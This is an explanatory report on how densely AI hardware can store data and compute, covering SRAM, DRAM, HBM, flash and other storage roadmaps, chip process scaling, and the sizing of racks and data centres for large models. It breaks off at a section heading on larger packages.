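# How compact could AI hardware become? Storage and processing density, their limits, and the physical size of large-scale AI computing

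## What has to fit inside an AI computer, and how is density measured?

Hardware density is the amount of data storage or computation that fits into a given area or volume. It has risen so much since the 1960s that a phone now outperforms machines that once filled rooms. But the largest artificial intelligence (AI) systems have also grown, and they run in purpose-built data centres that can draw as much electricity as a city. How compact these systems could become depends partly on how closely memory cells and transistors can be packed, and also on heat and how much computing people choose to do.

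The size of AI hardware can mean several things. The bare memory chips that hold a large language model would fit in a teaspoon. A working machine that runs the same model, with its processors, power supplies and cooling pipes, takes up a shelf in a cabinet taller than a door, plus a share of the equipment around it. A company that offers the model to the public fills whole buildings with hardware because many people use the model at once. A claim that AI hardware will shrink, or that it cannot, may be true of one of these volumes and false of another.

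### What the machine has to do

An AI model consists mainly of parameters, the numbers it has learned, which usually take 4 to 16 bits each. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the computer multiplies and adds using the parameters. The computer has to hold the parameters in memory, move them to the arithmetic units and calculate with them. It also has to take in electric power and release the same amount of energy as heat. Any one of these tasks can determine the machine's size.

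Memory often determines how much hardware an AI computer needs. Its capacity sets the minimum hardware on which a model can run, as Ma and Patterson (2026) point out in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. Two chip companies, Cerebras and Groq, tried to rely on SRAM, the fastest kind of memory, which sits on the processor die itself but stores few bits per area. Language models soon outgrew it, and both companies had to add DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) modelled a hypothetical processor with 512 megabytes of SRAM and no other memory. A model with a trillion 8-bit parameters would need nearly 2,000 of these processors. Four of NVIDIA's current Rubin processors would have enough memory for the same model, because each has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM),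 which is DRAM stacked in layers and placed beside the processor.

Moving the parameters can be harder than storing them. A Rubin processor can perform about 900 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte from its memory. Davies and colleagues estimate that serving 32 users at once with the 405-billion-parameter model Llama 3 requires only about 42 operations per byte, so most of the arithmetic units would stand idle. Engineers call this the memory wall. Moving data also now takes more energy than computing with it, according to *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026).

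Power equipment also takes up space. Today's AI cabinets distribute power at 54 volts, and at that voltage a one-megawatt cabinet would carry more than 18,000 amperes. NVIDIA, explaining its planned move to 800 volts, calculated that the 54-volt power supplies for such a cabinet would occupy up to 64 of its slots, leaving none for computing. The copper bars that carry the current could weigh 200 kilograms.

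Heat makes dense packing difficult because it leaves through surfaces, and stacking chips to save space increases the heat produced per unit of surface. This is called heat flux and is measured in watts per square centimetre. Ma and Patterson suggest running the processor in such a stack at low speed and voltage, so that it does less arithmetic but can sit close to the memory.

### Training a model, running it, and running many

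Training sets a model's parameters and takes weeks, whereas a person using the finished model expects an answer in seconds. The two jobs need machines of very different sizes. By a common rule of thumb, training takes 6 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training text, and running the model takes 2 per parameter for each token read or written. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, all used for every token, and learns from 20 trillion tokens. Training then takes about 1.2×10²⁶ operations. One cabinet of 72 Rubin processors, working at 40 per cent of its peak speed, would need seven and a half years, and a hundred cabinets would need four weeks. Four of those 7,200 processors can hold the trained model.

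Serving many users at once requires more hardware, but the increase is less than proportional because users can share one copy of the model's parameters. Each user needs a separate cache, a record of the conversation so far that the model uses at every step. For Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters, Davies and colleagues estimate that the cache for a 64,000-token conversation takes nearly 16 gigabytes. The whole system needs at least 385 gigabytes of memory to serve one user and 881 gigabytes to serve 32, about 2.3 times as much.

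The saving depends on sharing one set of parameters. Thirty-two models that had each learned different things would need 32 full sets, and 32 emulations of different people's brains presumably would too.

### The units

Areal density is the number of bits or transistors per square millimetre of chip surface. Chipmakers advertise it indirectly through the names of process nodes, the successive generations of manufacturing, but those names are misleading. IEEE Spectrum's *Experts Invent a New Way to Track Semiconductor Technology* reported that transistors of the "7-nanometre" generation had gates 15 nanometres long. It also described a proposal by engineers, including H.-S. Philip Wong of Stanford University, to replace the node name with three counts per square millimetre: logic transistors (38 million for the best technology of the time), main-memory cells (383 million), and connections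 between processor and memory (12 thousand). The proposal counts connections because a processor with many transistors is of little use if data cannot reach it.

Transistor density depends on how it is calculated. The figure usually quoted for a manufacturing process comes from a formula that Mark Bohr of Intel proposed in 2017. According to WikiChip, the formula takes a weighted average of the transistor densities of two standard circuits, one very small and one large. Finished chips also contain other circuits, so their density can differ from the quoted figure. A Rubin processor has 336 billion transistors on two dies, each close to the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure (about 850 square millimetres). That is roughly 200 million transistors per square millimetre.

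Volumetric density is the number of bits, operations per second, or watts per litre or cubic centimetre. Stacking layers can raise it without changing the layers themselves.

The basic unit of arithmetic is the FLOP, one operation on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of operations done per second, and FLOP/J is the number done per joule of energy. A FLOP/s figure means little unless the precision of the numbers is also stated. NVIDIA rates the same Rubin processor at 4×10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, 17.5×10¹⁵ with 8-bit numbers and 35×10¹⁵ with 4-bit numbers. These are peak rates, which real programs seldom reach.

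FLOP/J depends on which equipment is counted and how hard the chips run. NVIDIA's plan for a 100-megawatt site has 40,000 Rubin processors, which gives 7×10¹² FLOP/J at 8 bits. In its *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, the server maker Supermicro allots 5 megawatts to 1,152 of the same processors, which gives 4×10¹² FLOP/J.

### From the transistor to the campus

AI hardware comes in nested levels. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (Liang, 2025) distinguishes scaling up, which adds capacity inside one computing unit by improving a chip or joining several, from scaling out, which links many such units into a cluster. The Rubin generation serves as an example at each level.

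| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cell or transistor | A stored bit (sometimes several), or one switch | 336 billion transistors in one processor |
| Die | One piece of silicon cut from a wafer | One of the processor's two compute dies |
| Package | Dies and memory mounted as a single component | 2 compute dies and 8 HBM stacks: 288 GB, 1.75×10¹⁶ FLOP/s |
| Rack | A cabinet of computing equipment | 72 packages: 20.7 TB of HBM, 1.26×10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
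| Building | Racks, aisles, electrical and cooling rooms | 100 megawatts: 40,000 packages, 7×10²⁰ FLOP/s |
| Campus | Several buildings and their power supply | Up to a gigawatt |

Density falls at each step up this table because each level adds parts that the level below leaves out. A die needs wiring and control circuits as well as memory cells. A package needs a base to carry and connect the dies, and the memory has to line up along the processor's edges, where the connections are.

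Memory density falls by a factor of nearly 30,000 from a single HBM stack to the whole rack. The newest type of stack is 0.775 millimetres thick, as TrendForce (2025) reported from the published standard. If its footprint is a little over a square centimetre, it occupies about a tenth of a cubic centimetre. Each stack in a Rubin package holds 36 gigabytes, which gives about 360 gigabytes per cubic centimetre, or 360,000 per litre. The rack measures 1,200 by 600 by 2,300 millimetres in GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, or 1,656 litres, so its 20.7 terabytes of HBM come to 12.5 gigabytes per litre.

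GIGABYTE's rack has 18 processor trays, each one slot high, which together take up about a third of its height. Four power shelves take up another 12 slots. Nine trays hold the switches that connect the processors to each other, and bundles of cable, a copper bar and coolant pipes run along the rack. The trays also contain circuit boards, metal cold plates, general-purpose processors and a second, slower memory.

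A building also needs aisles so that people can reach the racks. Figures in watts per square metre can therefore mislead, because some count only the footprint of the racks, while Schneider Electric (2013) divides a room's power by its total floor area, including aisles. Builders also separate white space, which holds the computing equipment, from grey space, which Microsoft's *Key zones on the datacenter floor plan* defines as the area for power distribution, cooling and backup systems. Denser racks tend to need more grey space. A data-centre developer told Fierce Network in *Workhorses or werewolves?* that a 15-megawatt hall needs roughly three times the power infrastructure of an older 5-megawatt one. Liquid cooling also puts pumping units outside the hall. In Supermicro's plan, the racks of Rubin processors use at most 3.6 of every 5 megawatts, and the rest has to cover storage, networking,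 cooling and any reserve.

### Estimating the size of a machine

These quantities allow a rough estimate of how large a machine must be for a given job:

volume ≈ k × the largest of (V_memory, V_arithmetic, V_heat)

V_memory is the number of bytes to store divided by the bytes that fit in a litre. Dividing the required read rate, in bytes per second, by the read rate per litre gives a second value, and V_memory is the larger of the two. V_arithmetic is the required FLOP/s divided by the FLOP/s per litre. V_heat is the power in watts divided by the watts per litre that the cooling can remove. The multiplier k covers any power supply, cooling equipment and repair access that the densities do not already include.

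Davies and colleagues estimate speed in much the same way. They calculate how long the arithmetic and the memory reads each take, keep the longer time, and add the delays of communication between chips. Ignoring the shorter time is reasonable because the arithmetic and the memory reads happen at once. It is harder to justify counting only the largest volume, because memory and processors occupy different silicon and strictly their volumes should be added. But the sum of three volumes is at most three times the largest, and an error of that size is tolerable when the other uncertainties are factors of ten or more.

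The method uses two reference workloads. The first is a language model with 10¹² parameters of 8 bits each, or 1 terabyte. This is a realistic load for present machines, since NVIDIA uses models of about this size in its performance projections. The second is a brain-sized workload with 10¹⁴ stored values, taken as 100 terabytes, and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s of processing.

The next table estimates the size of the hardware for both workloads at the Rubin rack's densities. It assumes that the language model writes 20 tokens a second for one user and uses every parameter for each token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters per token, which reduces the reading and arithmetic but not the storage. For the brain-sized workload, the table assumes that each operation requires reading one value from memory.

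| Requirement | Language model (1 TB) | Brain-sized workload (100 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the data | 80 litres | 8,000 litres |
| Reading it fast enough | 24 litres | 1,200 litres |
| Arithmetic | 0.05 litres | 1.3 litres |
| Removing the heat | 4 litres | 180 litres |

Storage determines the size in both cases, and arithmetic hardly affects it. The brain-sized workload's data would fill five racks, but its arithmetic would use only about 6 per cent of the capacity of one of the 360 processors in those racks. The heat row uses Ma and Patterson's ballpark figure of 41 gigabytes per second per watt for HBM. At that rate, reading the values would take about 24 kilowatts, while the arithmetic would take less than 200 watts at NVIDIA's site-wide efficiency. The row leaves out the power that idle chips draw, so the true heat would be higher.

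The densities come from a complete rack, including its power shelves and cold plates, so k only has to account for the building. An estimate that starts from bare chips needs a far larger multiplier. The factor of 30,000 between an HBM stack and a rack doesn't show how large that multiplier should be, because designers devoted most of that rack to fast arithmetic, which a brain-sized workload would barely use. A machine designed for storage could be much smaller.

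The brain-sized figures are round numbers chosen for convenience. Published estimates of what a brain stores and computes differ by many orders of magnitude (see "How much hardware would one human-level mind need?"). If the true storage requirement were a hundred times smaller, the volume would fall from 8,000 litres to 80, the same as the language model takes today.

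## How densely can data be stored, and how far will that go by the early 2030s?

The estimate of 8,000 litres for the brain-sized workload assumed HBM in a rack that NVIDIA designed for fast arithmetic. Flash memory, the kind in phones and solid-state drives, could hold the same 100 terabytes on about 210 square centimetres of silicon, less than a third of a standard 300-millimetre wafer. But reading a whole flash chip takes about half a minute, compared with a hundredth of a second for a stack of HBM. The choice of memory affects a machine's size far more than any improvement manufacturers plan before the early 2030s.

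### SRAM has almost stopped shrinking

An SRAM cell has six transistors. Four form a loop that holds a 1 or a 0 as long as the power stays on, and two connect the loop to the wires that read and write it. Reading takes about a nanosecond. TSMC's *Memory* reports a density of 38.1 megabits per square millimetre (Mb/mm²) for the company's N2 process, in which each cell occupies 0.021 square micrometres. The cells alone would reach nearly 48 Mb/mm², but the circuits that select and read them take up part of the area.

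The cell had already reached that size in N5, TSMC's 2020 process. According to WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022), it shrank by 5 per cent in one version of the next generation, N3, and stayed the same in the other, although both were meant to fit 1.6 to 1.7 times as many transistors into the same area. WikiChip Fuse calculated that SRAM containing 40 per cent of a chip's transistors would cover less than 18 per cent of the chip in TSMC's 16-nanometre generation and nearly 30 per cent in N3.

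SRAM is hard to shrink because reading and writing require opposite things from the cell's connecting transistors. They have to be weak enough that reading doesn't change the stored bit, but strong enough that writing can flip it. Tiny transistors also differ randomly from one another. Daryl Seitzer of the chip-design company Synopsys explains in Semiconductor Engineering's *Memory Wall Gets Higher* that these differences make that balance harder to keep as the cell gets smaller. A large chip has hundreds of millions of these cells, and nearly all of them have to work.

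N2 introduced nanosheet transistors, in which the gate that switches the current wraps all the way around the channel. They have a higher ratio of "on" current to leakage, which helps because many cells share one wire, the bitline, and leakage from idle cells can hide the signal from the cell being read. LaPedus (2025) reports in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* that TSMC could therefore put 512 cells on a bitline instead of 256. Fewer bitlines need fewer supporting circuits, and the array's density rose by about 10 per cent. The cell itself is no smaller than in N5, and the densest cell in Intel's competing 18A process is the same size.

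Gopi Ranganathan of Cadence, another chip-design company, told Semiconductor Engineering that SRAM density now improves by less than 15 per cent per generation, compared with 50 to 100 per cent in the past. Two more generations at 15 per cent would bring density to about 50 Mb/mm². Chipmakers can also stack SRAM dies on a processor, as AMD has done since 2022, but the packaging is expensive.

### DRAM and the capacitor problem

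A DRAM cell needs only one transistor and one capacitor, which stores a tiny electric charge. A full capacitor is a 1 and an empty one is a 0. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to rewrite every bit many times a second. DRAM is about ten times slower than SRAM, according to TSMC, but about twelve times as dense. *ISSCC 2026* (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026) lists a density of 0.447 gigabits per square millimetre (Gb/mm²) for a Samsung phone memory chip and estimates 0.59 for a newer one from SK hynix. Graphics memory is usually only about 70 per cent as dense as phone memory, because the circuits for its faster connections take up more of the die.

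Each DRAM capacitor has to hold enough charge for the chip to detect, so manufacturers made capacitors deeper as they narrowed them to save area. The ratio of depth to width now exceeds 100 (大原, 2026, *「ビル100階建て相当」の超難工事! DRAM微細化が限界を超え前人未到の垂直化へ突入*). The Burj Khalifa, the world's tallest building, has a height-to-width ratio of about 9.

Some companies hope to make DRAM denser by standing the transistor upright. Today's DRAM cell covers 6F², where F is the smallest feature that a process can draw, and an upright transistor would reduce this to 4F². In theory, that would fit 1.5 times as many bits in the same area, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China could gain ground as DRAM makers redesign memory cells*. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT expects to launch the first such product by the end of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT president says company’s first 4F² DRAM will be a server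 DDR5* (2026). Micron has rejected the idea. Its technology chief, Scott DeBoer, calls the density advantage "a bit of a myth" and argues that the spacing between capacitors matters more than the layout of the cell, according to Asianet Newsable's *Micron Says Rival DRAM Design Has ‘Fundamental Problems’*. The dispute is still open because Samsung gave no density when it presented a 4F² chip in February 2026, and CXMT has given none for its product.

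The larger step would be 3D DRAM, which stacks memory cells in layers. Samsung has shown an experimental 16-layer version, according to *DRAM微縮走到極限，三星、SK海力士、鎧俠掀3D記憶體堆疊大戰* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 鉅亨網. DRAM is harder to stack than flash because each layer needs room for capacitors. Kwon Seok-joon, a professor at Sungkyunkwan University, told Korea JoongAng Daily that he expects the first 3D products in the early 2030s. He does not expect 4F² chips to compete on cost before 2029 or 2030.

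Until then, progress will probably be slow. Micron's next generation, due in the second half of 2027, will store around 25 per cent more bits per unit of area, according to *Micron details ambitious DRAM and NAND roadmap* in Tom's Hardware. Three steps of that size would nearly double the density, and the third will not arrive before 2030.

### HBM and the height of a stack

Thousands of copper-filled holes connect the dies in an HBM stack. A 12-layer, 36-gigabyte stack stores roughly 2.5 Gb per mm² of footprint. That is only about five times the density of one phone-memory die, because the holes and the wide connections take up room on every layer.

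Memory stacks can't grow much taller because a flat cold plate presses on both the processor and the memory beside it. The memory therefore can't stand higher than the processor's silicon, which is 775 micrometres thick, as Jaesik Lee of SK hynix explained in a talk reported in Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). To fit 16 layers and 48 gigabytes within that height, SK hynix thins each die to about 50 micrometres and halves the gaps between dies. But thinner dies contain proportionally more oxide, which conducts heat poorly. Joining the dies directly, copper to copper, would remove the solder bumps between them and leave more room for silicon, but Lee doesn't expect this before HBM5, the generation due around 2029.

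More layers also add capacity without adding much speed. At the same talk, the analyst Tanj Bennett said that a 20-layer stack delivers about 4 terabytes per second, which, averaged over all its layers, would make it slower than ordinary server DRAM, which is cheaper. Lee replied that training needs both capacity and speed, but he accepted that a system for running trained models might keep some data in slower memory.

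KAIST, a South Korean research university, projects stacks of 80 gigabytes for HBM5 and, in 2032, up to 120 gigabytes for HBM6, a little over three times today's 36 gigabytes (Tom's Hardware, *HBM development roadmap revealed*). It expects HBM5 to read at 4 terabytes per second and HBM6 at 8. The HBM5 figure may be too low, since SK hynix has already previewed a stack of the preceding generation, HBM4E, that reaches 4 terabytes per second (Mujtaba 2026, *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex*).

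Memory per processor will grow faster than the density of the memory stacks because packages are getting larger. NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, will have a terabyte of HBM4E in one package, according to Shilov's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray*. That is just enough for a trillion 8-bit parameters, but not for users' caches as well. TSMC expects packages to hold 20 to 24 stacks by the end of the decade, compared with 8 on a Rubin processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung teases new HBM5 with twice the performance of HBM4E* (2026). At 80 gigabytes per stack, they would hold 1.6 to 1.9 terabytes. More than half of the increase over Rubin would come from adding stacks, which take up more area.

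Samsung also wants to put HBM on top of the processor instead of beside it. *Samsung reveals next-gen memory with stacked HBM and 400-layer NAND* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a target of more than ten times the memory density of HBM5. Nothing else on the published roadmaps comes close, but the design is still a concept, and the processor's heat would pass directly through the memory.

### How flash grows, and what gets in the way

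A flash cell is a single transistor with a layer that traps electric charge. The charge stays there for years without power, and its amount sets the voltage at which the transistor switches on. A chip that can distinguish 16 levels of charge stores four bits in each cell. To build the chip, manufacturers lay down hundreds of thin films, etch deep, narrow holes through them and line the holes with charge-trapping material and silicon. Each hole becomes a string of cells, one for every memory layer it crosses.

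Because one hole makes so many cells, adding layers has been cheaper than shrinking the cells. Layer counts grew from about 24 in 2014 to 238 in 2022, according to TrendForce's *Kioxia, SanDisk to Demonstrate QLC NAND Using Multi-Stacked Cell Architecture* (2026). Kioxia and Sandisk have since developed a 332-layer chip that stores 37.6 Gb/mm² at four bits per cell, according to Kioxia's *Development of a 10th Generation 2Tb 4b/cell BiCS FLASH™ product* (2026). This is about a thousand times the density of TSMC's SRAM. Downing's *Samsung to reveal 500-plus-layer NAND with 1.5Tb per die in February* (2026) reports that in February 2027 Samsung will present a chip with more than 500 layers and a density of 42 Gb/mm². That chip stores three bits per cell, and a four-bit version with the same cells would reach about 55 Gb/mm².

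Deep holes are difficult to etch evenly from top to bottom. They also weaken the signal, because the cells in a hole share one thin silicon channel. The current that reads a cell must pass through all the others, and each added layer lengthens the channel and raises its resistance. The films also pull on the wafer and bend it. Flash chips erase cells in blocks, and adding layers makes the blocks larger and harder to manage. 鉅亨網 reports that weak currents and bent wafers become serious problems at 300 to 400 layers on one wafer. TrendForce cites industry estimates that put the ceiling at roughly 500.

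Manufacturers now plan to get past that ceiling by bonding several wafers of cells together. Kioxia and Sandisk have joined two 218-layer arrays and stored four bits per cell. Samsung has joined two 450-layer arrays, according to *Samsung bonds two 450-layer NAND cells into one chip* (Mujtaba, 2026). Its engineers had to redesign the tool that holds the upper wafer to keep the wafer flat, and they had to correct alignment errors. The chip is a prototype, and Samsung aims for about 1,000 layers around 2030.

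At Kioxia's present density per layer, 1,000 layers would store about 113 Gb/mm², three times as much as today (Kioxia forecast in 2024 that it would reach 100 Gb/mm² by 2027). Mujtaba reports a larger, fourfold gain, from 8 to 32 terabytes per drive. But Samsung's V9 generation already has 286 layers, according to TechInsights' *Memory Technology Roadmaps*. Going to 900 would only slightly more than triple that, so a fourfold gain would also need denser cells. Even with bonding, much of the cost remains because every finished chip uses silicon from at least two cell wafers.

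The dates are uncertain too. Samsung unveiled a 430-layer chip in 2026, but *Samsung's groundbreaking new storage could be limited to on-device AI products* (Shaik, 2026) reports that the company may reserve it for expensive phones and laptops. SK hynix doesn't plan to pass 400 layers until between 2029 and 2031, according to *SK hynix Unveils 2029–2031 Roadmap Featuring HBM5, GDDR7-Next, and 400+ Layer NAND* (TrendForce, 2025). Flash density could plausibly triple by the early 2030s, though perhaps not in every manufacturer's products.

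### Disks, tape and DNA

A hard disk stores bits by magnetising tiny regions of a spinning platter. Seagate's newest drives heat each region with a laser for less than a nanosecond while writing, which lets them pack the regions more tightly (Maruccia, *Seagate is now shipping HAMR disk drives holding up to 44TB*). If a 44-terabyte drive has ten platters of the usual size, it stores about 3 Gb per square millimetre of surface, less than a tenth of the density of flash. Data centres still buy disks because they cost less per terabyte than flash.

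Seagate plans 50-terabyte drives for late 2027, according to TechSpot's *Seagate aims to launch 50TB HAMR hard drives in 2027* (2026), and 100-terabyte drives by 2030. A 100-terabyte drive would need ten platters holding 10 terabytes each. The company's laboratory record was 6.9 terabytes per platter when Maruccia described the plan in *Seagate says its next-gen HAMR tech could push HDDs to 10TB*.

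Magnetic tape stores less data per square millimetre than SRAM, but it is only about 5 micrometres thick, and a cartridge contains roughly a kilometre of it. The latest cartridges hold 30 terabytes or more in about a quarter of a litre. A drive may have to wind the tape for a minute to find a file.

DNA is far denser than any of these. It stores data as a sequence of chemical bases, and because there are four kinds, each base can carry two bits. A base and its section of the strand weigh about 5.5×10⁻²² grams, so the theoretical maximum is about 450 exabytes (4.5×10²⁰ bytes) per gram. Real systems store much less per gram because they need many copies of each strand, as well as labels and error correction. Writing the data means building the strands chemically, and reading it means sequencing them, which usually takes hours.

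### The cost of waiting for data

The table compares these kinds of memory. The times are approximate, and the fourth column is each device's capacity divided by the speed at which it can deliver data.

| Memory | Density in 2026 | Wait for first data | Time to read it all once | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM (TSMC N2) | 0.038 Gb/mm² | 1 nanosecond | Microseconds | In production |
| DRAM (phone memory) | 0.36–0.59 Gb/mm² | Tens of nanoseconds | 0.05 seconds per die | In production |
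| HBM4 | 2.5 Gb/mm² of footprint | Tens of nanoseconds | 0.01 seconds per stack | In production |
| Flash | 37.6 Gb/mm² | Tens of microseconds | 30 seconds per chip | About 300 layers in products; 332 shown in February 2026 |
| Hard disk | 3 Gb/mm² of platter | 10 milliseconds | About a day | In production |
| Tape | 0.02 Gb/mm² of ribbon | A minute | About a day | In production |
| DNA | Up to 450 exabytes per gram in theory | Hours | Depends on the amount | Laboratory |

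The reference language model, with a trillion 8-bit parameters, takes up 8×10¹² bits. At Kioxia's density, it needs 2.1 square centimetres of flash, or four chips. In N2 SRAM, it needs 2,100 square centimetres, the whole surface of three 300-millimetre wafers.

Flash loses this advantage once the model has to run. Generating 20 tokens a second, with every parameter used for each token, requires reading 20 terabytes a second. Samsung's coming 1.5-terabit chip transfers 6.8 gigabits per second through each data pin. With the usual eight data pins, it could deliver at most 6.8 gigabytes a second, so reaching the required speed would take about 2,900 chips, each less than 1 per cent full, with a total of about 1,050 square centimetres of silicon. The same model fits in 28 stacks of HBM4 with roughly 400 square centimetres of DRAM, which can supply 92 terabytes a second, more than four times the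 required speed. Denser flash wouldn't reduce the number of chips unless their connections also became faster.

A system that reads most of its memory at every step therefore needs fast memory, because the densest storage is too slow, and its size depends on how dense that fast memory is. Flash becomes more practical for models that use only a fraction of their parameters per token. If the fraction were a thirtieth, about a hundred of the flash chips, with 35 square centimetres of silicon in total, could supply the parameters fast enough. The users' caches would still belong in DRAM, because they change constantly and flash wears out with repeated writing.

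Several companies are developing faster flash for this purpose. SK hynix and Sandisk have written a specification for high-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash chips the way HBM stacks DRAM. Kim Joungho of KAIST expects future systems to use HBM for speed and the new flash for capacity, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Joungho's KAIST Lab, Driving the Future of HBM with Vibrant Energy*. The Korea Times' *Samsung showcases chip 3D architecture strategy at SEMICON Taiwan* (2026) reports that Samsung plans to send out samples of its own stacked flash in 2028 and promises seven times the read speed of conventional flash storage. If that speedup applied to each chip, reading all the data on one would still take about 4 seconds.

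The problem is worse for much larger models. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which argues for wiring models permanently into hardware, considers one with 10¹⁸ parameters, a million times as many as today's largest. At 8 bits each, the parameters fill an exabyte. Flash that stores 30 Gb/mm² would need about 250 square metres of silicon to hold them. Stacked in layers 50 micrometres thick, the silicon would occupy 12.5 litres, equivalent to a cube about 23 centimetres wide. Wright and colleagues call this projection optimistic, since an exabyte of present solid-state drives would fill many cubic metres and cost many millions of dollars.

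Reading those parameters once over a connection of 1 terabit per second would take 8 million seconds, or about 90 days. Wright and colleagues conclude that models of this size are impractical on any computer that keeps its memory apart from its processor. But the read would take less than 13 hours at 22 terabytes a second, the speed at which a Rubin processor reads its HBM. If all the chips in the cube could send their data at once, it would take about half a minute, but the cube would have to shed a lot of heat. Micron is aiming for less than 1 picojoule (10⁻¹² joules) per bit in a planned memory for small devices. Even at 1 picojoule per bit, each pass through the parameters would release 8 million joules, or about 290 kilowatts for half a minute, from a block the size of a large cooking pot.

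## How much more processing will fit on a chip and in a package?

The hardware for arithmetic took up almost no space in the earlier estimates for running a single model, but the size of a training installation depends directly on how much arithmetic each processor can do. NVIDIA's processors have become nearly 18 times faster since 2022, but packing transistors more closely accounts for only about a factor of two. TSMC projects an even smaller gain from density in its published manufacturing plans up to 2029.

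### Gates, wires and cells

Designers build processors from standard cells, small ready-made circuits arranged in rows of equal height. A cell's width depends on the gate pitch, the distance between the centres of neighbouring transistor gates. Its height is the number of wires that can run across it, called tracks, multiplied by their spacing. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (alwaysbecurious, 2026) gives the dimensions that imec, a Belgian research institute, uses for the N2 generation. Six tracks spaced 22 nanometres apart make a cell 132 nanometres high, and the gate pitch is 48 nanometres.

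Gate pitch has nearly stopped shrinking. It was 57 nanometres in TSMC's N7 process, which entered production in 2018, according to Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm*. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* put it at 45 nanometres for N3, the tightest any contract manufacturer had reported at the time. Each pitch has to fit a gate, insulation on both sides and a metal contact. A shorter gate lets current leak through when the transistor is off, and a thinner contact has more resistance.

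Cell height has more room to shrink than gate pitch. N7 cells were 240 nanometres high, and the height has since fallen by almost half, while the gate pitch has fallen by less than a fifth. TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026) reports that imec expects gate pitch to reach fundamental limits after the A10 generation, around 2030, and later gains to depend increasingly on cell height. By A3, in 2038, imec projects a gate pitch of 39 nanometres and a cell height of about 50. The area of a cell would then be 3.2 times smaller than in N2, with gate pitch contributing a factor of 1.2 and height a factor of 2.6. Over twelve years, this comes to about 10 per cent more cells per square millimetre each year.

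### From fins to stacked transistors

Until recently, the most advanced transistors had upright fins of silicon, with the gate covering three sides of each fin. A transistor that carries a large current needs several fins side by side, which makes the cell taller. The nanosheet transistors in N2 have thin horizontal sheets stacked above one another, so the same current can flow through a narrower strip. But N2 fits only 1.15 times as many transistors into an area as TSMC's 3-nanometre generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC shares deep-dive details about its cutting edge 2nm process node* (2024). The improvement in power is larger, with a reduction of 24 to 35 per cent.

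The next change is to the power supply. In most chips, current enters at the top and passes through 15 or more layers of wiring to reach the transistors, and the power lines take space that signal wires could use. TSMC's A16 process moves the power lines to the back of the chip and connects them to the transistors from below. Ohara (2026), in *TSMCのA16プロセスの詳細が判明*, gives a density gain of 7 to 10 per cent over the N2 family and infers from this small gain that TSMC left the signal wiring largely unchanged. The main benefit is again electrical, with 15 to 20 per cent less power at the same speed. TSMC expects volume production in 2027, although 황 (2026), in *TSMC, 1.6나노 A16 개발·검증 성공⋯4분기 양산 전망*, relays a Taiwanese newspaper's report that it would start in the last quarter of 2026.

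A larger gain could come from stacking the transistors themselves. Logic circuits use two kinds of transistor, one that conducts when the gate voltage is high and one that conducts when it is low. Today the two sit side by side. A complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) puts one on top of the other, which could reduce the height of a cell to three tracks. alwaysbecurious cites experiments at Intel in which logic circuits shrank by 30 to 50 per cent. A 50 per cent reduction would double the density, though this is a one-time gain.

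CFETs are hard to make. Manufacturers can etch and fill both transistors as a single tall structure, which means working in deep, narrow gaps. They can also build the two separately, but then they must turn the wafer over twice, which distorts it and makes the layers hard to align. In imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies*, an improved process raised the share of working bottom transistors from 45 to 85 per cent, but a processor with hundreds of billions of transistors needs nearly all of them to work.

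imec thinks CFETs will most likely arrive with the A7 generation, in the early 2030s. Several companies have working samples. Ohara (2026), in *Samsungが次世代CFETの試作に成功*, describes stacked transistors from Samsung with a gate pitch of 42 nanometres, down from 48 two years earlier. TSMC has made a working SRAM cell from CFETs. IBM presented its own stacked design in June 2026 and expects it to allow at least another decade of shrinking, according to Chen (2026), in *IBM breaks sub-1nm barrier with 3D nanostack transistor platform*. None of these is a product yet.

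### What TSMC has promised up to 2029

TSMC manufactures NVIDIA's processors, so its plans largely determine how dense AI chips will be. *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 TSMC's A14 process was on schedule for trial production in 2027 and volume production in 2028. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026), logic circuits made with A14 will be 1.23 times as dense as those made with N2. For a chip that is half logic, 30 per cent SRAM and 20 per cent analogue circuits, A14 will be 1.2 times as dense as N2.

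N2 entered production in late 2025, three years before A14. The yearly growth for the mixed chip is therefore

1.2^(1/3) ≈ 1.063, or about 6 per cent.

A13, due in 2029, is the A14 design shrunk by 3 per cent in each direction, which saves 6 per cent of the area (TSMC 2026). Its density will be 1.2 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 1.28 times that of N2, a gain over four years that again averages about 6 per cent a year. At that rate, density doubles in about 11 years, whereas the pace usually called Moore's law, 41 per cent a year, doubles it every two.

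TSMC intends A13 mainly for phones and personal computers. For AI processors it offers A16, to be followed in 2029 by A12, which combines A14's transistors with power delivery from the back of the chip. TSMC has given no density for A12. Tom's Hardware expects A12 to improve on A16 about as much as A14 improves on N2, which would make it roughly 1.3 times as dense as today's N2 family. The AI processes would then improve no faster than the others.

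### Larger packages and stacked dies

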